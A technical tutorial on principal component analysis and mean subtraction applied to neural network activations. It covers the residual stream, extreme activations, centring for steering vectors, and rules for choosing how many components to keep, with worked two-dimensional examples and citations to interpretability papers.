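# Principal component analysis and mean subtraction for decomposing neural network activations

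## Activations, means, principal components and residuals

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a method for summarising data in which each observation is a long list of numbers. It finds the direction along which the observations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and continues until a few directions account for most of the variation. Mean subtraction comes before PCA and removes the average of all observations from each one, leaving only differences from the average. Researchers apply both to activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally, to find out what the network represents, isolate a concept such as anger, or remove unwanted variation.

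Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, credit principal component analysis to Pearson (1901) and Hotelling (1933). They also mention Elman, who used it in 1991 to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

### Activations and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list that the network computes at one layer for one input. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own activation at every layer, typically thousands of numbers long. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, the d numbers in an activation mark a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space. Such a list is a vector, which can be pictured as the point or as an arrow from the origin to the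 point.

Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer offers a convenient place to read activations from. Each token starts out as a vector that stands for that token alone. Every layer then has an attention module, which gathers information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

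h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ. This running vector is called the residual stream. Its value after layer 20 is the starting vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs of the first 20 layers added. (The equation omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that neighbouring components can mostly absorb.) The name is confusing in this context because the residual stream is not a residual in the statistical sense, which is what remains after a subtraction.

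The individual numbers, or coordinates, in a residual stream activation have no special significance. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why using word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. If an invertible linear transformation is applied to all the embeddings and undone in the weights that read them, the model computes exactly what it did before, even though the coordinates are entirely different. So there is little reason to expect the 812th number, say, to represent anger, though a direction that runs diagonally across many coordinates might.

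### Lengths, angles and spread in two dimensions

Two dimensions are enough to show every operation the methods use. This example uses an invented network whose activations each have two numbers, and four sentences that differ in emotion and language.

| Sentence | Activation | After subtracting the mean (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| happy, English | (7, 4) | (2, 1) |
| happy, French | (6, 5) | (1, 2) |
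| sad, English | (4, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| sad, French | (3, 2) | (−2, −1) |

The global mean is the average activation over the whole dataset, here (5, 3). Subtracting it from every activation is called centring, and shifts the activations so that their mean is at the origin.

A vector's length comes from Pythagoras' theorem, so (2, 1) has length √(2² + 1²) = √5, about 2.24. The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so (2, 1)·(1, 2) = 2 + 2 = 4. It is positive when the angle between the vectors is less than 90°, zero at 90°, and negative above 90°. Vectors at 90° to each other, such as (2, 1) and (1, −2), are called orthogonal. Dividing the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths gives the cosine, which ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between them. For (2, 1) and (1, 2), the cosine is 4/(√5 × √5) = 0.8.

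Cosines depend heavily on where the origin lies. The raw activations (7, 4) and (3, 2) have a cosine of 0.998, even though they come from sentences that differ in both emotion and language. After centring, their cosine is −1. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that shifting every activation by the same amount can change the cosines between raw activations but not those between centred ones.

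The projection of a vector onto a direction is the part of the vector that lies along that direction. For example, the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2 has length 1. The dot product u·(2, 1) is about 2.12, and multiplying u by this number gives (1.5, 1.5), the projection of (2, 1) onto u. Projecting out u means subtracting this projection from (2, 1), which leaves (0.5, −0.5), a vector orthogonal to u.

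Variance measures spread along one direction as the average squared distance from the mean. The first coordinates of the centred activations are 2, 1, −1 and −2, so their variance is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. The second coordinates have the same variance. Covariance is the average product of two centred coordinates, here (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. It is positive because the coordinates tend to rise and fall together. A covariance of zero means that they are uncorrelated.

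The variance is largest along the diagonal u, where it is 4.5, so u is the first principal component. The second must be orthogonal to u, so it is (1, −1)/√2, with variance 0.5. The first component therefore explains 4.5 of the total variance of 5, or 90%. In thousands of dimensions, the components can be computed directly from the covariance matrix using linear algebra.

### Concepts as directions

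These methods earn their place in interpretability through the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In the version of Elhage and colleagues, each feature (a property of the input, such as "mentions a cat") has a fixed direction w, and an activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength x of its feature:

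h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Word embeddings are a familiar example of features lying along directions. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is near the vector for "queen". We can also expect this structure because networks consist largely of weighted sums, and a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature that lies along a direction with a single weighted sum.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to be cautious about the hypothesis. GloVe, a set of word embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on analogies of the king-and-queen type but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark. The survey also describes an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers tried to recover the board using linear probes, which are weighted sums of an activation that predict a label. Probes for "black or white" reached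 only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99% on the same network, so the result depended on how the concept was defined.

The survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral, which weakens the case for the strong version. The weak version is nearly unfalsifiable because finding one linear feature confirms it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Any direction that these methods produce is best read with the same limits. The methods can still capture something of a circular feature because a circle lies in a plane and, as Yao and colleagues observe, a linear feature may have two or more dimensions.

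Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is a further complication. At most d directions can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks that were given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important at right angles, much as PCA would, and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored extra features at oblique angles, with some interference between them. It is still a hypothesis that large language models do the same. Many of their neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons arise without any shortage of dimensions.

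Features can be read even when their directions overlap. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the direction that represents a feature from the probe that reads it, and require only that each probe be nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions. To add numbers to their example of "cat" and "happy", let cat lie along (1, 0) and happy along (1, 1), 45 degrees apart. An activation with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 is (3, 1). The probe (1, −1) is orthogonal to happy and returns 3 − 1 = 2, the correct strength for cat. Projecting onto the cat direction returns 3, because happy also has a component along that direction. Garg and colleagues also prove that if at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store and linearly read all m. The number of features can therefore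 grow exponentially with the number of dimensions d, while PCA can return at most d components.

### The common form

All the decompositions split an activation into the same three parts:

activation = global mean + part in a chosen subspace + residual

A subspace is the set of points that multiples of some chosen directions can reach by addition: a line through the origin for one direction, a plane for two. In symbols, with μ for the global mean and u₁ to uₖ for orthogonal directions of length 1,

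h = μ + [u₁·(h − μ)]u₁ + … + [uₖ·(h − μ)]uₖ + r

and the residual r is whatever remains. With the diagonal as the subspace, the happy English sentence splits into (7, 4) = (5, 3) + (1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5). The equation holds for any subspace whatever, including a random one, so it cannot be evidence for anything. All the content is in how the analyst chose the subspace.

One choice is to keep the first few principal components, which depend only on the variance of the activations and not on what the inputs were about. The other is to use labels to compute factor effects. A factor is a property that varies across inputs, such as emotion or language, and a factor effect is the average activation at one value of the factor minus the global mean. The happy sentences average (6.5, 4.5) and the global mean is (5, 3), so the effect of "happy" is (1.5, 1.5). The effect of "English" is (0.5, −0.5).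 For a property that is either present or absent, researchers often use the difference of means instead, which here is happy minus sad, or (3, 3).

In this example, the difference of means between emotions and the first principal component lie along the same diagonal only because emotion moves the activations more than language does. Had language moved them more, the first principal component would have been the language direction, and the emotion effect would have stayed the same. Yao and colleagues point out that a difference of means needs no notion of length or angle, whereas PCA needs one to rank directions by variance. Doubling the scale of the second coordinate changes the difference of means to (3, 6), which is the old arrow in new units. The first principal component then has a slope of about 2.3, whereas the old one would have a slope of 2 in the new units.

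Researchers put the common form to three uses. Elman used it to describe how a network's states change as it processes text. A second use is to isolate a concept. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) does this for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. The researchers averaged the residual stream activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions, which yields one factor effect per emotion.

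The last use of PCA is to remove unwanted variation, as the same study did. The emotion vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so Sofroniew and colleagues ran PCA on emotionally neutral transcripts, took enough leading components to explain half the variance, and projected them out of the emotion vectors. This step assumes that whatever varies most in neutral text is irrelevant to emotion, which isn't guaranteed. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), which fitted neutral components to 12,810 examples, warns that the procedure may also discard information about sentiment. The step seems to have made little difference in the Claude study, since the qualitative findings also held with the raw vectors.

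### What principal component analysis assumes

*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) lists three assumptions of PCA: linear combinations of the original measurements are enough to describe the data, large variance indicates important structure, and the components are orthogonal.

PCA cannot recover a variable that is a nonlinear function of the data. For example, the angle of a Ferris wheel determines a passenger's position, but PCA cannot recover the angle because it is not a weighted sum of the passenger's height and horizontal distance. Similarly, two components can span the plane of the weekday circle, but neither component corresponds to the day.

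Shlens calls the assumption about variance strong and sometimes incorrect. In the four-sentence example, language accounts for only 10% of the variance. An analyst who kept one component and treated the rest as noise would discard language, even though it is a perfectly regular property of the sentences.

PCA requires its directions to be orthogonal for convenience, because this makes the problem solvable with standard linear algebra. Shlens compares PCA to exploring a town by driving down its longest road and then allowing only right-angled turns, which works badly if the roads don't meet at right angles. For a given number of directions, PCA provably reconstructs the data with the smallest mean squared error, even if none of these directions matches a concept.

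Principal components depend on the dataset as much as on the network. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compared PCA with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them. Both methods were fitted to five collections of text, using two text-embedding models. Between 26% and 59% of the autoencoder features recurred from one collection to another. For PCA the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%, so a principal component found in news articles may not exist in conversations.

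The word "orthogonal" is often used for two different conditions: directions being at right angles in activation space, and factors being uncorrelated, meaning that their values do not vary together in the data. The four sentences meet both conditions. The emotion effect (1.5, 1.5) and the language effect (0.5, −0.5) are at right angles because their dot product is zero, and emotion and language are uncorrelated because each emotion occurs equally often in each language. If most of the happy sentences had been English, their average would have included part of the language effect.

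## Collecting activations and subtracting their mean

Every decomposition starts from a table with one row per activation and one column per coordinate. The analyst chooses which activations to include, and that choice can affect the mean and the principal components as much as the network does.

### Layer, token positions and pooling

The analyst first chooses where in the network to read activations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses a typical setup, with activations taken at every position from the final transformer block, after the MLP and before the last layer normalisation. M texts of L tokens each then give M × L activations.

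The choice of layer can change the result drastically. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ran PCA at each layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The first principal component explained 10% of the variance after the first block, 93% after the fourth, 45% after the eleventh and 6% after the final normalisation. In copies of the network with random weights, it never explained more than about 5%. The peak in the middle layers comes from a few extreme tokens, discussed below.

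Middle layers are still a common choice for studying meaning. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, report that comparing texts by their activations works best at intermediate layers, while generating text benefits from the full depth. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) uses layer 10 of the genomic model Evo because extreme activations begin at layer 11.

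Position matters because in most language models a token receives information only from earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the whole text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found later tokens harder to reconstruct, possibly because their activations contain more features.

To get one activation per text, researchers often pool the token activations, usually by averaging them. This keeps what the tokens share and shrinks what is specific to each. Pooling also changes how much each text counts toward the global mean. A 1,000-token text counts a hundred times as much as a 10-token text when every token enters separately, but the two count equally when each enters as one average.

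### Extreme activations

Some tokens have activations far larger than all the others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single coordinate of the activation vector whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occupy two fixed coordinates and occur only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The larger one averages about 2,557, while the median magnitude is 0.2. Both appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. They barely depend on the input text, so they reveal almost nothing about it.

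Sun and colleagues distinguish massive activations from outlier features, which are coordinates that are large at many tokens. None of LLaMA2-7B's ten outlier features coincides with a massive activation. Steadily large values at every token mostly shift a coordinate's mean, while a huge value at a single token mostly inflates its variance.

Suppose one coordinate equals 2,500 at the first token of every 100-token text and zero elsewhere. Its mean is 25, which no token has as its value, and its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 2,500², or about 61,900. If each of the model's other 4,095 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.5, their variances total only about 1,024. The first principal component therefore points along the extreme coordinate and explains 98% of the variance. Centring does not help, since it only moves the first token's value from 2,500 to 2,475. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the mean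 falls to 0.6, but the coordinate still accounts for 60% of the variance.

Measurements on real models are similar. Across ten language models, Delisle and Tan found that the first component explained 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers. This share is smaller for longer texts. In one test on Pythia-160M, it was 88% with passages of 128 tokens and 33% with passages of 2,049.

Mean pooling can turn the same problem into a spurious factor. A value of 2,500 at the first token adds 50 to the average over a 50-token text, but only 12.5 to the average over a 200-token text. The first principal component of the pooled activations could then track text length.

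Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether extreme tokens cause this concentration by deleting what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. That token's activation vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the activations no longer collapsed towards one direction.

Massive activations seem to help the network control attention. Sun and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the tokens that have them, and that a model trained with explicit bias terms in its attention modules did not develop them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, where the MLP is the main cause. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their output, and the extreme first token reappeared inside that channel. The bias and channel results are compatible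 if the attention biases served the same function as massive activations and the extra channel did not.

### Normalising lengths and excluding tokens

One remedy is to divide each activation by its length, so that an extreme token counts no more than any other. This also removes differences in strength, so (2, 1) and (4, 2) become the same vector. If the activations share a large offset, it mostly determines their raw lengths, so normalising before centring gives a different result from normalising afterwards.

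The other remedy is to leave extreme tokens out. Many analysts drop the first position, which works for some models and fails for others. Delisle and Tan recomputed PCA on different sets of tokens and obtained these shares of variance for the first component:

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
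| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Special tokens are markers such as the one some models place at the beginning of every text. The Llama result depends on that marker. Without it, dropping the first position lowered the share only from 98% to 91%, so extreme activations must also have occurred at other positions.

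Extreme tokens can be filtered out by the length of their activations, without knowing their positions. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed tokens whose activations were more than 5, 10 or 20 times as long as the median. At an early layer, each cutoff removed 0.8% of the tokens and reduced the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. At a late layer, a cutoff of 20 removed nothing and left the share at 75%, while a cutoff of 10 reduced it to 8%. Recomputing the share after filtering is worthwhile because a cutoff that works at one layer may not work at another.

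Excluding tokens from the analysis leaves the network unchanged, but removing their activations from the network can harm its performance. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. A decomposition fitted without these tokens cannot describe them. Delisle and Tan trained a sparse autoencoder on filtered GPT-2 activations, and it reconstructed ordinary tokens about as well as one trained on the unfiltered activations. But on all tokens, its squared error outside the first component was 77 times the variance there, compared with 0.14 times for the other autoencoder.

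### Why activations sit away from the origin

Activations are spread unevenly around the origin, even for ordinary tokens. This tendency to favour some directions over others is called anisotropy, and it usually shows up as high cosine similarity between unrelated texts. The term covers both a mean far from the origin and unequal variance around that mean, and subtracting the mean removes only the offset.

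In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) measured the average cosine between pairs of residual stream activations. They found a substantial offset in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX and a much smaller one in two Llama-2 models. Models can differ even more in their token embeddings, the vectors a transformer starts from. Among six recent models in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

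There is no agreed explanation for anisotropy. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, review proposals that attribute it to the training objective, the updates for rare tokens, or self-attention. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) supports the self-attention explanation with evidence that anisotropy also arises in transformers for other kinds of data, and links it to sharply focused attention. Bernas and colleagues emphasise word frequency. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens varied less during training than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5. They argue that this hides curved structure and favours a few straight directions. The pattern was weak or absent in EuroBERT, a third model family.

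Another guess, from ojorgensen (2023) in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, is that an offset lets the network tell weak and strong versions of a feature apart after layer normalisation, which rescales every activation to a similar length. The offset makes the two versions point in different directions, whereas without it they would become identical after rescaling.

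Bernas and colleagues also cite work that questions whether anisotropy is a defect. Some measures of it are unreliable, and activations that form clusters cannot always be evenly spread. Subtracting the mean is useful whether or not anisotropy is a defect, because the shared offset obscures the differences between activations that the analyst wants to compare.

### What centring changes

Take four activations: (10, 3, 0), (10, −3, 0), (10, 0, 3) and (10, 0, −3). Their mean is (10, 0, 0), which has length 10, and each differs from it by a vector of length 3. The deviations of the first and third activations are orthogonal to the mean and to each other. The raw cosine between these two activations is nevertheless

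(10 × 10 + 3 × 0 + 0 × 3) / (√109 × √109) = 100/109 ≈ 0.92

After centring, they are (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), with a cosine of 0. The high similarity came entirely from the offset.

Centring affects PCA for the same reason. Write each activation as h = μ + d, where μ is the global mean and d the deviation from it. Multiplying a column vector by its own transpose gives a matrix of all products of its coordinates:

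hhᵀ = μμᵀ + μdᵀ + dμᵀ + ddᵀ

Averaged over the dataset, the two middle terms vanish because the deviations average to zero. The average of ddᵀ is the covariance matrix C, so

average of hhᵀ = C + μμᵀ

PCA on uncentred activations analyses this sum instead of C. In the example, C has a variance of 4.5 along each of the last two coordinates and none along the first, while μμᵀ adds 100 along the first. The first uncentred component is therefore (1, 0, 0), the direction of the mean. It accounts for 92% of the total, but the activations don't vary along it, since they all have the same first coordinate.

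The first component need not match the mean exactly. If the activations vary greatly in another direction, it can point along that direction or partway towards it. But the match can be very close in a real network. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of about 0.99 between the mean and the leading direction of the uncentred inputs to a late MLP in Qwen3-0.6B. The mean also grew relative to the activations as training went on. Standard PCA routines centre the data automatically, but singular value decomposition, the algorithm they usually use, does not.

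A dominant first component can come from a shared offset, in which case centring removes it, or from a few extreme tokens, in which case it remains.

### The mean that LayerNorm subtracts

Dataset centring averages each coordinate over all activations and subtracts the resulting mean vector from each activation. Many transformers also subtract a mean in LayerNorm, which averages the coordinates of a single activation, subtracts that number from each of them, and rescales the result.

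The four sentences from the earlier example show the difference:

| Sentence | Activation | Minus the dataset mean (5, 3) | Minus the mean of its own coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy, English | (7, 4) | (2, 1) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| happy, French | (6, 5) | (1, 2) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| sad, English | (4, 1) | (−1, −2) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| sad, French | (3, 2) | (−2, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

LayerNorm's subtraction removes the direction in which all coordinates are equal. In this two-dimensional example, that direction is the diagonal, which represented emotion, so happy and sad sentences in the same language become identical. In a model with thousands of coordinates, the subtraction still removes only one dimension. The vectors in the last column average (1, −1), not zero, so a dataset that has passed through LayerNorm still needs centring. Some newer models use RMSNorm, which rescales without subtracting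 anything.

### Mean-centring for steering

Steering changes a network's output by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. In 2023, Jorgensen and colleagues showed that centring makes a practical difference to steering. They averaged a model's activations over a target dataset, such as 200 fantasy stories, and subtracted the average over a sample of ordinary training text. They reasoned that the first average contains the behaviour of interest plus an offset common to all text, and that the second approximates that offset.

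As a first check, they looked up which tokens each vector promotes most strongly in GPT-2 XL's output. Without centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all gave the same list, beginning "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive". With centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", the science fiction list with "humankind" and the sports list with "exhilar".

In a test on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, researchers averaged activations from prompts that demonstrated a task, such as naming a country's capital, then added the average to the final token's activation in a prompt without demonstrations. At layer 15, mean-centring raised accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and English-to-French translation, and the other four improved only slightly.

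Centring helped at most layers of GPT-J but not all. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where anisotropy was greatest, but differences in anisotropy between layers did not predict the benefit. Text length can also affect the result because the averages cover all token positions. A target dataset of short texts contains proportionally more first tokens than a sample of long texts, so part of the first tokens' extreme activations can remain after the subtraction.

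### All-but-the-top

Mean-centring for steering drew on an older recipe for word embeddings. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, noticed that the vectors in every set they tested shared a large offset, between a sixth and a half as long as the average vector. After centring, much of the remaining variation lay along a few directions. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean of all word vectors.
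2. Run PCA on the result.
3. Project out the leading components, about one for every 100 dimensions.

Mu and Viswanath remove the leading components, whereas the usual practice is to keep them and discard the weak ones. They justify this by noting that the leading components largely reflected how common a word is, which gives little information about its meaning.

They tested the recipe by comparing cosines between word vectors with human ratings of similarity. Processing improved agreement with the ratings on all seven datasets for word2vec and on six of seven for GloVe. On the remaining dataset, GloVe's score dropped from 77.0 to 74.4, although they claimed consistent improvement. On sentence similarity, the average gain over 21 datasets was 4%. Analogy scores changed by only 0.4%, as expected, since subtracting one word vector from another already cancels the offset. *Effect of Post-processing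 on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applied the same steps to word vectors taken from language models.

The number of components to drop has to be found by experiment. For Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, the old rule would suggest dropping about eight. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on this model's activations twice, from different random starting points, and checked how many of the 50 most important features recurred. On the original activations 4% did, compared with 86% after removing one component, 90% after removing two, and 74% to 84% after removing between 5 and 50. One component therefore caused nearly all the problem here, whereas in word embeddings it was spread over several. As with the neutral-text components in the Claude study, a leading component is not necessarily a nuisance.

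### Choosing the reference mean

Subtracting a mean removes whatever the reference dataset has in common, so the reference determines what the remaining vector represents. The happy English sentence, (7, 4), gives three different answers:

| Reference | Its mean | What remains | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four sentences | (5, 3) | (2, 1) | effect of "happy" plus effect of "English" |
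| English sentences | (5.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | effect of "happy" |
| sad English sentence | (4, 1) | (3, 3) | happy minus sad |

All three are correct, but for different questions. The second row uses the mean of activations that share one value of a factor. Splitting activations by known factors is also based on this kind of mean.

ojorgensen shows the same effect in GPT-2 XL. When the reference was general text, the vector for sports stories promoted words such as "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which belong to dramatic writing as much as to sport. When it was a set of stories in several genres, the top words included "applause", "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". The second reference had removed what stories have in common. This is an informal demonstration on one model, and it assumes that the contributions of "sports" and "story" simply add up.

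Using an opposite concept as the reference is riskier. Subtracting the activation for "hate" from the activation for "love" cancels the offset, but unless the two concepts lie along a single line, the result mixes "more love" with "less hate".

The leading components also depend on the data used to compute them. Mu and Viswanath computed theirs over a whole vocabulary and contrasted this with a method that computes them separately for each collection of sentences. With that method, the first component may encode what news articles have in common if the collection is headlines, or what tweets have in common if it is tweets.

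The Claude study subtracted the mean across 171 emotions. This removed anything common to every emotional story, so the vector for anger describes how anger differs from the average emotion on the list. Adding twenty near-synonyms of "sad" to the list would shift that average and change every vector, even though the network stayed the same. The differences between pairs of emotion vectors would not change, because the same mean is subtracted from both.

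## Computing principal components and choosing how many to keep

### The algorithm

Put the n centred activations in a matrix X, with one row per activation and one column for each of the d coordinates. Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors X into three matrices:

X = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are orthogonal directions of length 1 in activation space. S is diagonal and holds the singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. U has one row per activation. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that the columns of V are the principal components whenever X is centred. Everything else follows from the three matrices:

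1. Component j is vⱼ, the jth column of V.
2. The scores are the entries of XV, which equals US. Each score is the position of one activation along one component.
3. The variance along component j is sⱼ²/n. (Some software divides by n − 1, which leaves the shares unchanged.)
4. The explained variance of component j is sⱼ² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.
5. The reconstruction from k components is the global mean plus each of the first k components multiplied by its score, and the residual is what remains.

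For the four sentences, the singular values are √18 and √2, which give the variances 4.5 and 0.5 found earlier. The scores are:

| Sentence | Centred activation | Score on (1, 1)/√2 | Score on (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy, English | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| happy, French | (1, 2) | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| sad, English | (−1, −2) | −2.12 | 0.71 |
| sad, French | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | −0.71 |

With one component, both happy sentences have the same reconstruction, (6.5, 4.5), and only their residuals differ.

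Jolliffe and Cadima warn that terminology varies. Some authors call the scores "principal components" and the directions "loadings".

After centring, PCA on n activations gives at most n − 1 components with nonzero variance, however wide the model is. PCA on the 171 emotion vectors from Claude could therefore give at most 170 such components.

Many PCA tutorials recommend first dividing each column by its standard deviation, which helps when the columns have different units, such as metres and kilograms. Activations don't mix units, and rescaling each coordinate separately would treat individual coordinates as meaningful, which they mostly aren't in the residual stream.

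### What the best approximation guarantees

The first k principal components reconstruct the centred activations with the smallest total squared error possible for any k-dimensional subspace (the Eckart–Young theorem). The average squared error per activation is the sum of the variances of the discarded components. If the variances differ, the best subspace of k + 1 dimensions contains the best one of k dimensions, so an analyst can add components without recomputing the earlier ones.

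This guarantee applies only to the subspace, not to the individual directions inside it. Suppose the first two components have variances of 40 and 20. Rotating both by 45 degrees within their plane gives two new directions with a variance of 30 each. The total is still 60, and every reconstruction is unchanged. PCA returns the original pair only because it requires the first direction to have as much variance as possible, and there is no reason to expect a network's concepts to be arranged that way.

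Statisticians sometimes use this freedom to make components easier to interpret. Varimax, the most popular method according to Jolliffe and Cadima, rotates the retained components until each has a few large entries and many small ones. This suits data whose columns are named measurements, such as tooth length, but is harder to justify for the residual stream. The rotated components can also change considerably if the analyst keeps one more component.

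### Arbitrary signs and rotating components

If v is a principal component, so is −v, with the sign of every score reversed. Jolliffe and Cadima analysed 88 fossil teeth, and their plot has the large teeth on the left, but other software could put them on the right. A label such as "the positive end is happy" therefore applies to only one fit. To compare two fits, the analyst has to match the signs first or use the absolute value of the cosine between components.

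Rotation between samples is a more serious problem. Take two uncorrelated coordinates with true variances of 1.1 and 1.0, so that the first component lies exactly along the first coordinate. In a sample of 400 independent activations, the measured covariance will typically be off by about 0.05. The angle θ by which this error turns the component satisfies

tan 2θ = 2 × 0.05 / (1.1 − 1.0) = 1

so θ is 22.5 degrees. Errors in the measured variances can even swap the order of the two components. If the true variances are 10 and 1 instead, the typical error in the covariance rises to 0.16, but the component turns by only about 1 degree.

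The Davis–Kahan theorem extends this to any number of dimensions by bounding the angle between the true subspace and the estimated one. The bound is proportional to the error in the covariance matrix and inversely proportional to the gap between the variances inside the subspace and those outside it (*Spectral Methods for Data Science*, 2020). The original theorem involves both true and estimated variances, but *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) gives a version that needs a gap only between the true ones.

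Components 7 and 8 computed from one sample may be mixtures of components 7 and 8 computed from another. The plane they span can still be stable if its variances are well separated from those of the other components. Claims about such a plane are safer than claims about either component.

### Rules for how many components to keep

Suppose that a dataset has 33 components, with variances of 40, 20, 10 and thirty of 1. The total is 100, so each variance is also a percentage. The simplest rule is to keep enough components to reach a chosen share of the variance:

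| Target share | Components kept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 70% | 3 |
| 90% | 23 |
| 95% | 28 |

Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% as a common but subjective cut-off. It gives a sensible answer here only because of the number of weak components. With three hundred components of variance 1 instead of thirty, the total variance would be 370, and even the 50% rule would keep 118 components. A variance threshold is reasonable for limiting reconstruction error, but it is a poor way to count meaningful directions.

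In the **elbow method**, the analyst plots the variances in descending order and keeps the components before the curve flattens, here the first three. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, call this a subjective search for a gap. The method works well when the gap is as large as the one between 10 and 1, but when the variances decline smoothly, two analysts can reasonably choose different elbows.

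**The noise edge.** Random matrix theory can replace the judgement by eye with a calculation. Pure noise does not give equal variances in a finite sample, because some directions vary more than others by chance. If all d coordinates are independent with variance σ², the largest measured variance will be close to

σ² (1 + √(d/n))²

This is the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. With 330 activations of 33 coordinates and σ² = 1, it is 1.73. The variances of the thirty weak components would slope from about 1.7 down to about 0.5, and the rule would keep the other three. The edge depends heavily on the sample size. For 10 million activations of 4,096 coordinates, it is only 4% above the true variance, but for 85 activations of 2,560 coordinates, it is 42 times the true variance.

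The formula assumes that the noise is equally strong in every coordinate and that the activations are independent. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that activations from the same document are often highly correlated. A million tokens therefore count as fewer than a million independent observations, and the calculated edge will be too low.

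**Permuted data.** Parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, estimates the noise edge from the data. The usual version shuffles each column of X separately, which preserves each coordinate's variance but removes the correlations between coordinates. In the form Dobriban and Owen describe, the analyst makes 19 shuffled copies and keeps the first component if its singular value is greater than the largest singular value of every copy. The second component is compared with the second-largest values, and so on until a component fails. If the data were pure noise, the first component would pass about one time in twenty.

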